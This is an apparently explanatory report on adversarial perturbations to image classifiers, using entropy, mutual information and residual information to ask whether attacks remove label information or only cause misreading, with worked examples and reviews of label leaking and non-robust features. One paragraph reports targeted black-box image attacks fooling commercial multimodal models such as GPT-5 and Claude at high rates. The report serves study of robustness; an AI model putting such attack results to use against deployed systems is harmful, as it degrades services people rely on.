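# Measuring how much label information an adversarial perturbation removes

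## What is an adversarial perturbation, and how is information about a label measured?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change that an attacker makes to a classifier's input, or to one of its hidden layers, to cause a wrong answer. Photographs are the standard case. In *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) describe a picture that the image-recognition network VGG-19 labels "robin" with 98.23% confidence. When they shifted each pixel by at most 4 steps on the usual 0-to-255 brightness scale, the network misclassified the picture, although the two versions look the same to a person.

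It is hard to say what the attack did. The bird is still plainly visible, so the picture seems to have kept whatever identifies it as a robin, yet the network now classifies it differently. Information theory, the branch of mathematics that measures uncertainty, lets us describe the change more exactly by comparing how much anyone could learn about the label from the clean picture with how much they could learn from the attacked one.

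### Classifiers, budgets and attacks

A classifier turns an input into a list of probabilities, one for each label, and its answer is the label with the highest probability. A neural network does this in layers, each of which computes a list of numbers from the list before it. Any of these intermediate lists is a hidden representation of the input. For example, *Adversarial Training Reduces Information and Improves Transferability* (Terzi, Achille and colleagues, 2021) uses the one just before the final, linear step. Cutting a network at some layer splits it into a lower part, which computes the representation, and an upper part, the decoder, which turns the representation into label probabilities. Below, X is the clean input, Y its true label and T the representation.

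An attacker adds a perturbation δ to an input x, trying to find the δ that most increases the classifier's loss. The size of δ, measured by a norm, must not exceed a budget ε, because otherwise the attacker could replace the image with a picture of something else. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length of δ, treated as a vector.

A few budgets have become conventional. *VanillaBench* (2026) takes its budgets from the public leaderboard RobustBench: 8/255 in ℓ∞ or 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, which contains tiny images in ten classes, and 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet, which contains larger photographs in a thousand classes. Pixel values here run from 0 to 1, so 8/255 is about 3% of the range. The two CIFAR-10 budgets allow different perturbations. An image of 32 by 32 pixels in three colours has 3,072 values, and changing every one by 8/255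 gives a perturbation of ℓ2 length 1.74, over three times the ℓ2 budget. An attacker with the ℓ2 budget can instead concentrate the perturbation on a handful of pixels and change them by more than 8/255.

A budget can also apply on average. *Robust Machine Learning via Privacy/Rate-Distortion Theory* (Wang, Aeron and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes a maximum limit, which holds for every input, from an average limit, which lets the attacker leave some inputs unchanged and change others by more than ε. At the same ε, the attacker does at least as well under the average limit and may well do better.

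Attackers differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, they know the network's architecture and weights, so they can compute exactly how the loss responds to each pixel. The robin attack was a white-box attack that used the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel one step in the direction that raises the loss. In a black-box attack, they see only inputs and outputs, so they often build the perturbation on a different model and hope it transfers. In a grey-box attack, they have partial knowledge of the network. An attack is targeted if it aims for a particular wrong answer and untargeted if any wrong answer will do. Most attacks change pixels, but Guo and colleagues also describe latent-space attacks, which alter a hidden representation directly.

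### How often attacks succeed

The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified inputs that the attack turns into errors, though definitions vary. Guo and colleagues divide by all adversarial examples, which overstates the attack's success. If a classifier is wrong on 20% of clean images, an untargeted attack that changes nothing would have a 20% success rate. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) test random noise in *PRBench*, they exclude inputs that the model already misclassified, because they don't consider keeping a wrong answer to be meaningful robustness.

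Many papers instead report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs for which no perturbation within the budget causes an error. Researchers can't check every perturbation, so they run several strong attacks, usually the four-method ensemble AutoAttack, and count the inputs that the model still classifies correctly. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) points out that this result is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a stronger attack may exist that no one has found.

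The best-known defence is adversarial training, which fits the network to attacked images and gives partial protection. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists four ImageNet classifiers trained this way with a perturbation budget of 4/255. Under AutoAttack at the same budget, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 62.3% for the best, Swin-L, and from 71.0% to 42.2% for the weakest, ResNet-101. These drops correspond to attack success rates of about 22% and 41%.

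Large commercial models that take images as well as text are also vulnerable. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, ran a targeted black-box attack on 100 pairs of images and reported success on 97% of them for GPT-5, 85% for Gemini-3.5-Flash and 70% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. An attack counted as successful if the model's description of the attacked picture was similar enough to its description of the attacker's target picture, which is a looser standard than for a classifier. The perturbation budget was large, at 16/255, and the attack was weaker at smaller budgets. The best earlier attack in their comparison succeeded only 20% of the time on Claude at the same budget, so that low rate reflected the limits of the earlier attack rather than the robustness of the model.

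### Equal size, unequal harm

ε is a poor measure of the harm a perturbation does. Zhang and colleagues compared the effects of adversarial attacks and random noise on ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers, with both limited to 8/255 per pixel value. A ResNet-18 kept 97.6% of its correct answers under noise and none under AutoAttack. The much larger ViT-L kept 99.3% under noise and also none under AutoAttack.

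At the same limit, uniform noise is usually a smaller perturbation than an attack, because most of the noise stays well inside the limit while an attack tends to push right up against it. The same experiments also tested uniform noise at a limit of 0.08, two and a half times 8/255. That noise has a root-mean-square size of about 0.046 per pixel value, and an attack limited to 8/255 cannot exceed 0.031, so the noise is larger by either norm. ViT-L still kept 95.2% of its correct answers, and ResNet-18 kept 76.2%.

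Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, use geometry to explain the gap in size between adversarial and random perturbations. If the boundary between two labels is flat, the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's answer is perpendicular to the boundary. A random perturbation in d dimensions has only about 1/√d of its length in that direction, so it must be roughly √d times as long to cross the boundary. For photographs of ImageNet size, √d is about 400. Fawzi et al. also proved that a similar result holds for curved boundaries if the curvature is small enough.

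If the attacker can only perturb the input within a random subspace of m dimensions, the factor drops to √(d/m), so with 1% of the dimensions the attacker needs a perturbation only ten times the minimum. Fawzi and colleagues measured this on LeNet and VGG networks, and the average came within about 10% of the prediction.

ε limits the size of a perturbation, but the perturbation's effect depends almost entirely on its direction. Counting errors measures the effect on one classifier, but doesn't show whether a better classifier could still recover the label. Determining that requires a measure of the label information itself.

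### Entropy, mutual information and KL divergence

Five quantities are enough for this. With logarithms to base 2, all of them come out in bits.

- H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y) is the entropy of the label: the average number of bits of uncertainty about Y before seeing anything.
- H(Y|T) = −Σ p(t,y) log₂ p(y|t) is the conditional entropy: the bits of uncertainty about Y that remain, on average, for someone who knows T.
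- I(T;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|T) is the mutual information: the bits by which knowing T reduces the uncertainty about Y.
- I(X;Y|T) = H(Y|T) − H(Y|X,T) is the conditional mutual information: the further bits about Y that X would supply to someone who already knows T.
- KL(P‖Q) = Σ p(y) log₂ [p(y)/q(y)] is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence: the expected cost in bits of using the probabilities Q when the labels really follow P. It is never negative, and it is zero only when P and Q are equal.

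The sums run over all possible values and become integrals where T is continuous. Polyanskiy and Wu (2023) develop the full theory in *Information Theory*.

Suppose half the pictures in a collection show robins and half show wrens, so H(Y) is 1 bit. Let T be a crude representation of each picture, a single yes-or-no feature that matches the true label in 90% of the pictures of either bird. Knowing T leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the label, so I(T;Y) is 0.53 bits. If the full picture X leaves no doubt about the bird, it supplies the remaining 0.47 bits, which is I(X;Y|T). Real collections have more labels, which raises the maximum label information to 3.32 bits for ten equally common classes and 9.97 bits for a thousand.

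In the same example, learning that T = robin moves the label probabilities from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.9, 0.1). The KL divergence of the new distribution from the old is 0.53 bits. This equals I(T;Y) because mutual information is the average KL divergence of the label distribution given T from the label distribution without it. The order of the arguments matters, since swapping the two distributions gives 0.74 bits.

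Terzi and colleagues compare noise and attacks by using the KL divergence to measure how far a small perturbation of ℓ2 length ε shifts the probability distribution of a network's internal representation. For the worst perturbation, the divergence is about ε²/2 times the largest eigenvalue of a sensitivity matrix, which records how strongly the representation responds to each direction of change in the input. For white noise of the same size, it is about ε²/2 times the average eigenvalue. If a network has a few very sensitive directions among thousands of insensitive ones, the average can be tiny and the maximum large, so noise is again harmless while attacks are damaging.

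### Log loss, and the least that any decoder can reach

A decoder takes T as input and assigns a probability q(y|t) to each label. Its log loss, or cross-entropy, on one example is −log₂ q(y|t), where y is the true label. The loss is zero if the decoder gives the true label probability 1, one bit if it gives 1/2, and about ten bits if it gives 1/1000. Training usually minimises the average log loss, though most software uses natural logarithms and reports the loss in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

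How low can the average go? Adding and subtracting the log of the true conditional probability p(y|t) splits it in two:

E[−log₂ q(Y|T)] = H(Y|T) + E[KL(P(Y|T) ‖ q(Y|T))]

The first term does not depend on the decoder. The second is an average KL divergence, so it is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the decoder outputs the true conditional probabilities, q = P(Y|T). The lowest log loss that any decoder can reach from T is therefore H(Y|T). Wang and colleagues use this result to reduce the contest between an attacker and an ideal classifier to a problem about conditional entropy alone.

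"Any decoder" means one with no limit on size, training data or computing time. Actual decoders do worse. In the bird example, the best possible decoder reports 90% confidence and has an average loss of 0.47 bits. An overconfident decoder that reports 99% has an average loss of 0.68 bits. A decoder that swaps the best decoder's probabilities for the two birds has an average loss of 3.0 bits, more than the 1 bit it would lose by ignoring T and giving each bird 50%. T and H(Y|T) are the same in all three cases, so a high loss alone is not evidence that the label information is gone.

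### Why processing cannot add label information

A network computes its representation from the input and has no other access to the label. In symbols, Y → X → T is a Markov chain: once X is known, T and Y are independent, so T can offer nothing about the label that X does not already offer. The data-processing inequality follows:

I(X;Y) ≥ I(T;Y)

The reason takes two lines. Write I(X,T;Y) for the information that X and T together carry about Y, and expand it in both possible orders:

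I(X,T;Y) = I(X;Y) + I(T;Y|X) = I(X;Y), because I(T;Y|X) is zero in a Markov chain.

I(X,T;Y) = I(T;Y) + I(X;Y|T) ≥ I(T;Y), because I(X;Y|T) cannot be negative.

TU Berlin's *Fundamental Inequalities* summarizes the data processing inequality as "no processing can create information". Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare apply the inequality to a one-to-one function and then to its inverse to show that such a function leaves mutual information unchanged. For example, shuffling the pixels of every picture by one fixed rule would ruin most classifiers' accuracy but remove no label information.

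The inequality depends on the chain, which holds by construction for an ordinary network on clean data. However, an attacker who uses the true label to choose δ creates a second path from Y to the representation. When the chain holds, the two expansions also show that I(X;Y) exceeds I(T;Y) by exactly I(X;Y|T). This term is the residual information, which is the information the input still provides about the label once the representation is known.

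## What is residual information, and when does it measure a loss?

Residual information is an average. For a single input x with representation t, the quantity that goes into the average is the information distortion:

d(x,t) = D_KL[P(Y|X=x) ‖ P(Y|T=t)]

The first distribution gives the label probabilities for someone who sees the input, and the second for someone who sees only the representation. Suppose a picture makes it certain that the bird is a robin. The distortion is 0.15 bits if the probability of "robin" given the representation is 0.9, and 3.32 bits if it is only 0.1.

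### Where the measure comes from

The formula comes from the theory of compression. Rate-distortion theory gives the fewest bits that can describe a signal at a given level of distortion, but it first needs a distortion function, a rule for how bad it is to replace x with t. That rule is hard to choose for speech, because a transcript discards almost everything in the sound wave and still keeps the words.

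Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, got around this by naming a second variable Y that determines what matters, such as the transcript. They then looked for the representation T that minimises

I(X;T) − β I(T;Y)

The first term is the cost of describing X in detail, and β sets how much each bit about Y is worth. The best rule for assigning inputs to representations turns out to be

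p(t|x) = [p(t)/Z(x,β)] exp(−β D_KL[P(Y|X=x) ‖ P(Y|T=t)])

where Z only makes the probabilities add up to 1. Ordinary rate-distortion theory has a solution of the same form, with the chosen distortion function d(x,t) where the KL divergence stands here. Tishby and his co-authors had not assumed a KL divergence anywhere, so they argued that it is the natural distortion measure for the problem.

In *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015) applied the method to the layers of neural networks and called the average distortion "residual information". Geiger and Kubin (2012) had already studied the same quantity as "relevant information loss" in *Signal Enhancement as Minimization of Relevant Information Loss*, and they credited the definition to earlier work by Plumbley on neural networks.

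None of these papers is about attackers. *Derivation of Information-Theoretically Optimal Adversarial Attacks with Applications to Robust Machine Learning* (Yi, Mudumbai and Xu, 2020) came close to using the KL distortion to measure attacks, since it looked for the attack that leaves the least mutual information between the degraded signal and the label. The KL distortion became a measure of attacks in *Adversarial Attacks to Latent Representations of Distributed Neural Networks in Split Computing* (Zhang, Abdi and colleagues, 2023, revised 2024). In split computing, a phone runs the first layers of a network and sends the representation to a server, which runs the rest. An attacker on the wireless link can alter that representation. The paper uses information distortion to compare such attacks with attacks on the input, and argues that at equal distortion the attack on the hidden layer does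 less harm.

### Deriving the average

Let T be whatever representation the decoder receives, attacked or not. The average distortion over all pairs of input and representation is

E[d(X,T)] = Σ p(x,t) Σ p(y|x) log₂ [p(y|x)/p(y|t)]

If Y → X → T is a Markov chain, t adds nothing about the label once x is known, so p(y|x) = p(y|x,t). Making this substitution in both places gives

E[d(X,T)] = Σ p(x,t,y) log₂ [p(y|x,t)/p(y|t)]

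The logarithm of the ratio is a difference of two logarithms, and each averages to a conditional entropy:

E[d(X,T)] = H(Y|T) − H(Y|X,T) = I(X;Y|T)

This is the residual information. The chain also implies that H(Y|X,T) = H(Y|X), and so

I(X;Y|T) = H(Y|T) − H(Y|X) = I(X;Y) − I(T;Y)

The last expression is the gap in the data-processing inequality, which is what most people would mean by a loss. The middle expression describes the same loss in terms of prediction, as the extra log loss the best decoder incurs when it uses T instead of X.

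That decoder must be the best one for the data it receives. When T comes from an attack, P(Y|T=t) is the distribution of labels among attacked examples with representation t, so it depends on how the attacker behaves. Using label probabilities from clean data would give a different number.

Residual information counts only information about the label. Geiger and Kubin illustrate this with principal component analysis, which keeps a few directions of a data set and drops the others. For continuous data, the total information loss is infinite because each dropped coordinate could take any of infinitely many values. But the loss of relevant information can be zero if the remaining directions contain all of it. Similarly, a network that ignores the background of a bird photograph may discard most of the picture without losing any information about the label.

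### What the values mean

Under the Markov chain, residual information lies between zero and I(X;Y).

Residual information is zero when the label probabilities given the representation T equal those given the input X, for every pair of input and representation that occurs. Even then, T may look nothing like X, and the classifier's actual decoder may get every answer wrong.

Residual information reaches its maximum, I(X;Y), when T is independent of the label. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026), which is about removing capabilities from such models, calls this complete removal. The best decoder can then only predict how common each label is, with a log loss of H(Y). The maximum depends on the task. If inputs are unambiguous, a residual of 0.5 bits is half of the label information for two equally common classes, but only about 5% of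 it for a thousand.

When the input determines the label, H(Y|X) is zero, and residual information equals H(Y|T), the uncertainty about the label that remains once the representation is known. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, believe that many if not most real classification problems are like this, since people usually assume that each input belongs to one class. The exceptions include images that human labellers disagree about.

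They also note that the label can look fixed because no input occurs twice in most training sets. Each picture then has exactly one recorded label, so H(Y|X) computed from the data set alone is zero even if the labellers chose at random. The relevant distribution is the one the pictures come from, where the same ambiguous picture might have received another label.

If the input determines the label, an accurate network has little residual information on clean data at any layer. The network's log loss is an upper bound on H(Y|T) at each layer, because the remaining layers are one possible decoder. If the average log loss is 0.2 bits, each layer has at most 0.2 bits of residual information. Kolchinsky et al. make the related point that the layers of an accurate classifier can differ in how much they compress the input but differ little in how well they predict the label.

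### A one-bit example

Let Y be a fair coin toss, written as 0 or 1, and let X be a copy of Y that is wrong 10% of the time. Someone who sees X still has H(Y|X) = 0.469 bits of uncertainty about Y, so I(X;Y) is 0.531 bits.

An attacker who sees X but not Y now flips X with probability 0.2, and the decoder receives the result, T. T is wrong if the copying error or the flip occurs, but not both:

0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26

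An error rate of 26% leaves H(Y|T) = 0.827 bits of uncertainty, so I(T;Y) is 0.173 bits. The residual information is therefore 0.531 − 0.173 = 0.358 bits, and the attack removed about two thirds of the label information in X.

Averaging the distortion gives the same number. The label probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 given X, and 0.74 and 0.26 given T. If the attacker left a bit alone, both distributions favour the same label and the distortion is 0.116 bits. If the attacker flipped it, they favour opposite labels and the distortion is 1.324 bits. The average is 0.8 × 0.116 + 0.2 × 1.324 = 0.358 bits. The untouched bits also have some distortion because a decoder can't distinguish them from flipped bits and has to treat every bit as less reliable.

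The residual rises with the flip probability until 0.5, where T is independent of Y and the residual reaches its maximum of 0.531 bits. Above 0.5 it falls, and an attacker who flips every bit removes no information. A decoder that takes T at face value is then wrong 90% of the time, but reversing T raises its accuracy from 10% to 90%.

### Separating the attack from the network

When an attacker changes the input of a real network, the network's own layers may also lose label information. If Y → X → X′ → T′ is a Markov chain, where X′ is the attacked input and T′ its representation, the two losses add up:

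I(X;Y|T′) = I(X;Y|X′) + I(X′;Y|T′)

Geiger and Kubin state this for any cascade of two systems and again credit Plumbley. Writing each term as a difference of mutual informations proves it, because I(X′;Y) cancels.

Suppose the bit from the example passes through a noisy layer after the attack, and the layer flips it 5% of the time. The final bit's residual information is 0.392 bits, of which 0.358 come from the attack and 0.034 from the layer. Without the attack, the final bit's residual would be 0.115 bits, so the attack raised it by only 0.277 bits. This is less than 0.358 because some of the information the attack removed would have been lost in the layer anyway.

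The rise in residual information is the right measure of the damage to a given classifier. It equals H(Y|T′) − H(Y|T), the increase in the best decoder's log loss at that layer. I(X;Y|T′) alone also includes the label information that the network loses without an attack.

### Another quantity with the same name

This report uses "residual information" for I(X;Y|T), as Kirsch, Lyle and Gal (2020) do in *Unpacking Information Bottlenecks*. Some papers use the term for I(X;T|Y), which swaps the label Y and the representation T. That quantity measures what the representation retains about the input beyond what the label already implies, such as the lighting or the background. Fischer (2020), in *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck*, trains networks to keep I(X;T|Y) small and calls an upper bound on it "residual information". Kirsch, Lyle and Gal call I(X;T|Y) "redundant information".

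I(X;Y|T) and I(X;T|Y) can move in opposite directions. In the one-bit example, T equals X when there is no attack, so I(X;Y|T) is zero and I(X;T|Y) is 0.469 bits. After the attacker flips 20% of the bits, I(X;Y|T) rises to 0.358 bits and I(X;T|Y) falls to 0.105 bits.

### An attacker who uses the label

The derivation relied on the Markov chain. This was safe for Tishby and his co-authors, since whoever designs a compressed code computes it from X alone. An attacker who also has access to Y need not do so. Without the chain, expanding I(X,T;Y) in both possible orders gives a general identity with one more term:

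I(X;Y|T) = I(X;Y) − I(T;Y) + I(T;Y|X)

The new term is the label information that T contains and X does not. It is never negative, so residual information can overstate the loss but never understate it. A residual of zero still guarantees that no label information was lost, but the residual can now be positive even when none was lost.

In an extreme case, the attacker flips X whenever it is a correct copy of Y and leaves it alone whenever it is wrong, so T = 1 − Y. A decoder that reads T as the label is wrong every time, so this is the most successful attack possible by the usual count of errors. However, T determines Y completely, so the attacked signal carries 1 bit about the label, while the clean one carried only 0.531 bits. The residual information is 0.531 − 1 + 0.469 = 0.

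The table compares this attack with the random flips and with two other attackers who know the label. All values are in bits.

| Attack | I(T;Y) | Loss, I(X;Y) − I(T;Y) | Residual, I(X;Y\|T) | Average distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.531 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flips 20% of bits at random | 0.173 | 0.358 | 0.358 | 0.358 |
| Flips 20% of bits, choosing only correct ones | 0.119 | 0.412 | 0.446 | 0.363 |
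| Flips X whenever Y = 1 | 0 | 0.531 | 1 | 0.531 |
| T = 1 − Y | 1 | −0.469 | 0 | infinite |

The chain holds in the first two rows, and the last three columns agree there but differ in the other rows. The attacker who flips only correct bits does more damage than the random one at the same average budget. In that case, the residual is slightly too high and the average distortion is too low.

Flipping X whenever Y = 1 produces a T that shows only whether X was a faulty copy of Y. T alone gives no information about Y, so all 0.531 bits that X carried about Y are lost. But X and T together determine Y, so the residual is 1 bit, almost twice what X carried. In the last row, the average distortion is infinite because T rules out a label that X leaves possible. For attackers like these, the loss has to be computed directly as I(X;Y) − I(T;Y).

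The extra term I(T;Y|X) cannot exceed H(Y|X), the uncertainty about the label that remains once the clean input is known. If the input determines the label, the term is zero and the chain holds whatever the attacker does. For example, an attacker who recognises a robin in a photograph and uses that label to choose the perturbation has learned the label from X, so the chain still holds.

The chain fails when the attacker's copy of the label contains information that the picture doesn't. For example, a photograph may show a dog on a sofa and be labeled "sofa" only because one annotator chose that label. An evaluation script that reads the label from the data set can then encode that choice in the perturbation.

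Restricting the test to correctly classified inputs removes the problem, because on those inputs the true label equals the network's answer, which is a function of the input. Zhang and colleagues' main experiments use 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet images, so the chain that their derivation assumes holds on that sample, even for attacks that use the label.

### Label leaking

Something like the T = 1 − Y attack has happened by accident. The fast gradient sign method computes its perturbation from the loss on the true label, so the perturbation depends on that label. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) trained the image classifier Inception v3 on a mixture of clean ImageNet images and images attacked with this method, then tested it on 50,000 other images with perturbations of up to 2, 4, 8 or 16 brightness steps.

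The network was more accurate on attacked images (between 86.2% and 88.7%) than on clean ones (76.6%). At a budget of 8, it made about half as many errors on attacked images as on clean ones.

They called the effect label leaking. By their definition, a label has leaked if the network correctly classifies a picture attacked using the true label but misclassifies the same picture attacked without using it. They attribute this to the simple, predictable change that a one-step attack makes, which a network can learn to recognise during training.

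Two comparisons support this. When a network was trained and tested with a one-step attack that targets the class it considers least likely, accuracy was 77.3% on clean images and between 72.0% and 73.4% on attacked ones, so the attack lowered accuracy, as expected. The effect also disappeared with iterative attacks, which take many small steps and produce more varied perturbations. The least-likely-class attack doesn't use the true label, so it preserves the Markov chain. An iterative attack on the true label doesn't preserve the chain, so the label could in principle still leak to another decoder.

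Label leaking can go unnoticed. The same researchers re-examined an older classifier of handwritten digits and found 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images at the budget where leaking was worst. The attack caused many more errors than the leak corrected, so the total number of errors looked normal.

*Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2023) gives more direct evidence that networks use the perturbation to classify images. When the researchers generated one-step perturbations from an incorrect label, the network tended to classify the image as that label. A network that relied only on the object would not do this. The paper calls the behaviour "self-fitting" because the network learns to recognise a pattern that its own gradients produced.

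This is a known way for adversarial training to fail, in which the network becomes very good at resisting one attack but loses its defence against stronger ones. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports a run on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 in which, around the thirteenth pass through the data, accuracy suddenly rose against the one-step attack and fell against a ten-step attack. In a similar run, *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) found that the one-step attack moved most of the misclassified pictures to their correct label.

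It's less clear whether leaking adds label information or only makes it easier to read. If a photograph already determines its label, I(X;Y) is at its maximum and no perturbation can raise it, so the attack has only rewritten the label in a form this particular network can classify more easily. If the photograph is ambiguous, the attack may add up to H(Y|X) bits. The accuracy figures are consistent with both explanations, and ImageNet probably has pictures of both kinds. In either case, the network's accuracy under this attack is a poor measure of its robustness.

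Kurakin and his co-authors recommend that evaluators avoid one-step attacks based on the true label, and suggest using the network's most likely label instead. This restores the Markov chain, because the most likely label depends only on the input. It also does not change the attack success rate, because the two labels are the same on correctly classified inputs.

The substitution worked poorly for training, though. A network trained on one-step attacks against its own predictions had 40.0% to 43.2% accuracy under the fast gradient sign method, barely above the 36.7% to 40.7% of a network with no adversarial training. Training on attacks that aim for a random or least likely class gave 72.2% to 76.5%. Even those figures may be slightly too high, since accuracy rose as the attack's budget grew from 2 to 8, a pattern the researchers attribute to label leaking in the test attack.

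## Does an attack that fools a network remove information about the label?

A successful attack raises a network's log loss, and it may do so through removal or misreading. Removal destroys label information, so every decoder does worse. In misreading, the information survives in a form that the network decodes incorrectly. The log loss splits exactly into these two parts.

### Splitting the loss

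Let q be a frozen decoder, meaning the one the network learned on clean data, and let T′ be the attacked representation. On attacked examples, the average log loss is the best possible loss plus an average KL divergence, just as on clean ones:

E[−log₂ q(Y|T′)] = H(Y|T′) + E[KL(P(Y|T′) ‖ q(Y|T′))]

A rise in the first term, H(Y|T′), means the attack removed label information. The KL term measures how much the decoder misreads T′, and it would be zero for a decoder that output P(Y|T′). Real networks also misread clean data a little, so only the increase in each term is due to the attack.

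In the one-bit example, the clean bit X matches the label Y 90% of the time. The best decoder for clean data gives 90% probability to the value it receives, and its loss is 0.469 bits. The table shows how this fixed decoder does as the attacker flips more of the bits.

| Bits flipped | Accuracy | Log loss | Rise from removal | Rise from misreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.469 | 0 | 0 |
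| 20%, at random | 74% | 0.976 | 0.358 | 0.149 |
| 50%, at random | 50% | 1.737 | 0.531 | 0.737 |
| All | 10% | 3.005 | 0 | 2.536 |

Random flips of 20% raise the loss by 0.507 bits, 0.358 from removal and 0.149 from misreading. The best response to this attack is to keep the same answers but report 74% confidence instead of 90%. The misreading is therefore only overconfidence, and removal causes the whole fall in accuracy.

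Flipping every bit raises the frozen decoder's loss far more, by 2.536 bits. The whole increase comes from misreading, because a decoder that reverses each bit brings the loss back to 0.469 bits.

Removing label information can't raise H(Y|T′) above H(Y), but misreading can raise the loss without limit. An average loss above H(Y) is therefore enough to prove misreading. With ten equally common classes, H(Y) is 3.32 bits, so if an attack raises the average loss to 10 bits, at least 6.68 bits come from misreading.

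Accuracy far below chance is also a sign that label information survives. If a network with two labels gets every attacked input wrong, the other label is always right, so all the label information survives. With ten labels, an answer that is always wrong rules out only one of them, which guarantees just 0.15 bits of information about the label.

These figures depend on P(Y|T′), which depends on what the attacker does across all inputs. Suppose the attacker flips every bit in a randomly chosen half of the messages, and the decoder can't tell which half. This case corresponds to the 50% row of the table, where all the information is gone. An attacker who learns that the decoder now reverses every bit can also stop flipping them, which makes the decoder wrong again.

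### Perturbations that can be undone

The always-flip attack removes no information about the label because it is invertible, and a one-to-one function leaves mutual information unchanged. The same is true of any attack whose result depends only on the input and is different for every input. If the attacker alters a hidden layer in a one-to-one way, the residual information at that layer stays at its clean value.

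For example, an attacker who adds the same pattern to every picture removes no label information, however many errors the pattern causes, because anyone who knows the pattern can subtract it. (Clipping is an exception. Pixels pushed past pure black or white lose the excess.)

An attack removes label information only if it produces inputs that could have come from originals with different label probabilities. A deterministic attack can do this only by merging originals, such as turning a robin picture and a wren picture into the same picture. If the budget is ε, the two originals must lie within 2ε of each other. Merging two robin pictures removes no label information if both are unambiguous. A random attack can instead turn each input into one of many outputs, some of which could also have come from an input of another class, as the random bit flips do. Noise that creates no such overlap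 between classes removes no label information.

A photograph has thousands of pixel values, so two attacked photographs will almost never be identical. The usual attacks are therefore unlikely to remove much label information from the picture itself. Human vision also supports this, since a person is another decoder. If people can still correctly name the bird in every attacked picture, H(Y|X′) is zero and the attack has removed no label information from the input, whatever the network outputs.

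### Information that attacks add

An attack may also add information to an image. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They trained an ordinary classifier, then perturbed its training images until it gave each one a chosen wrong label t. They labelled each perturbed image t, so the new training set looks entirely mislabelled to a person. They then trained a new classifier on only this set and tested it on clean images with correct labels.

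They built two such sets. In the random-target set, they drew the new label t at random for each image, so an image's visible content does not predict t. In the fixed-target set, t was always the class after the true one on the list. Visible content does predict t there, but a classifier that learned to use it would misclassify clean test images.

| Training set | Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on clean Restricted ImageNet |
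|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random-target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Fixed-target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Restricted ImageNet groups some of ImageNet's classes into a few broad ones. On CIFAR-10, chance is 10%.

Ilyas and his co-authors conclude that the perturbations contain patterns that people can't see but that also occur in natural images of class t. They call these patterns non-robust features, because a small perturbation can make them indicate another class. The shape of a dog is a robust feature, and it still indicates "dog" after the attack.

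On clean CIFAR-10 images, the new classifier trained on the fixed-target set gave the true class 43.7% of the time and the class after it 16.2% of the time, so it had learned more from the perturbations than from the visible content. When the researchers instead built the set by attacking an adversarially trained network, the result reversed, and the classifier gave the true class 5.8% of the time and the class after it 65.5% of the time.

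So these attacks added information about t while leaving the picture's own evidence about the label visible. In the fixed-target set, the added information also identifies the true label, since anyone who knows the rule can work it out from t. In the random-target set, t carries no useful information about the true label, so the added pattern is misleading. Training on clean pictures doesn't teach a network which kind of evidence to discount, because both kinds agree in those pictures.

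Label information can still disappear inside the network. In another experiment, Ilyas and his co-authors altered an image until the network's last hidden layer responded almost as it did to an unrelated image. The altered image still looked mostly like the original. If the two responses matched exactly, the layer would no longer distinguish the altered image from the unrelated one, even though they plainly differ. The label information lost from the picture, I(X;Y|X′), could then be zero while the information lost between the picture and the layer, I(X′;Y|T′), was large.

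### Replies and later tests

Some of the accuracy from training on the random-target set comes from robust features, which a targeted attack can also shift slightly towards t. Because t is random, the visible content does not counteract this shift. To measure the effect, Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, trained a linear classifier on ten features that small perturbations provably cannot reverse. Its accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images was 23.5% after training on the random-target set, but only 6.81%, below chance, after training on the fixed-target set. (Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, which is the ImageNet figure; the CIFAR-10 total was 63.3%.) The fixed-target result is therefore better evidence, even though its accuracy is lower.

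A different objection is that perturbations aren't needed. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a network briefly, to 63.1% test accuracy, then kept only the 18,768 training images it misclassified and labelled them with its wrong predictions. A new network trained on these unperturbed images reached 49.7% accuracy on the real test set. Wallace's explanation is that the wrong labels contain information about the first network, which the second one learns.

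Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, answer that this is the same kind of learning. A network that calls a horse on grass a frog has associated green backgrounds with frogs, and that association is somewhat useful on real images. Their answer seems right, but the two designs differ. A network's natural mistakes already depend on what is in the picture, whereas t is chosen at random, so any link between the picture and t must come from the perturbation.

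However, some attacks do not add a useful pattern. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) built perturbations that push one network towards the wrong class while keeping ten similar networks' predictions correct. When limited to a size of 8/255, these perturbations fooled the chosen network 98.6% of the time, but only 0.8% of them transferred to a newly trained network, compared with 52.1% for ordinary attacks.

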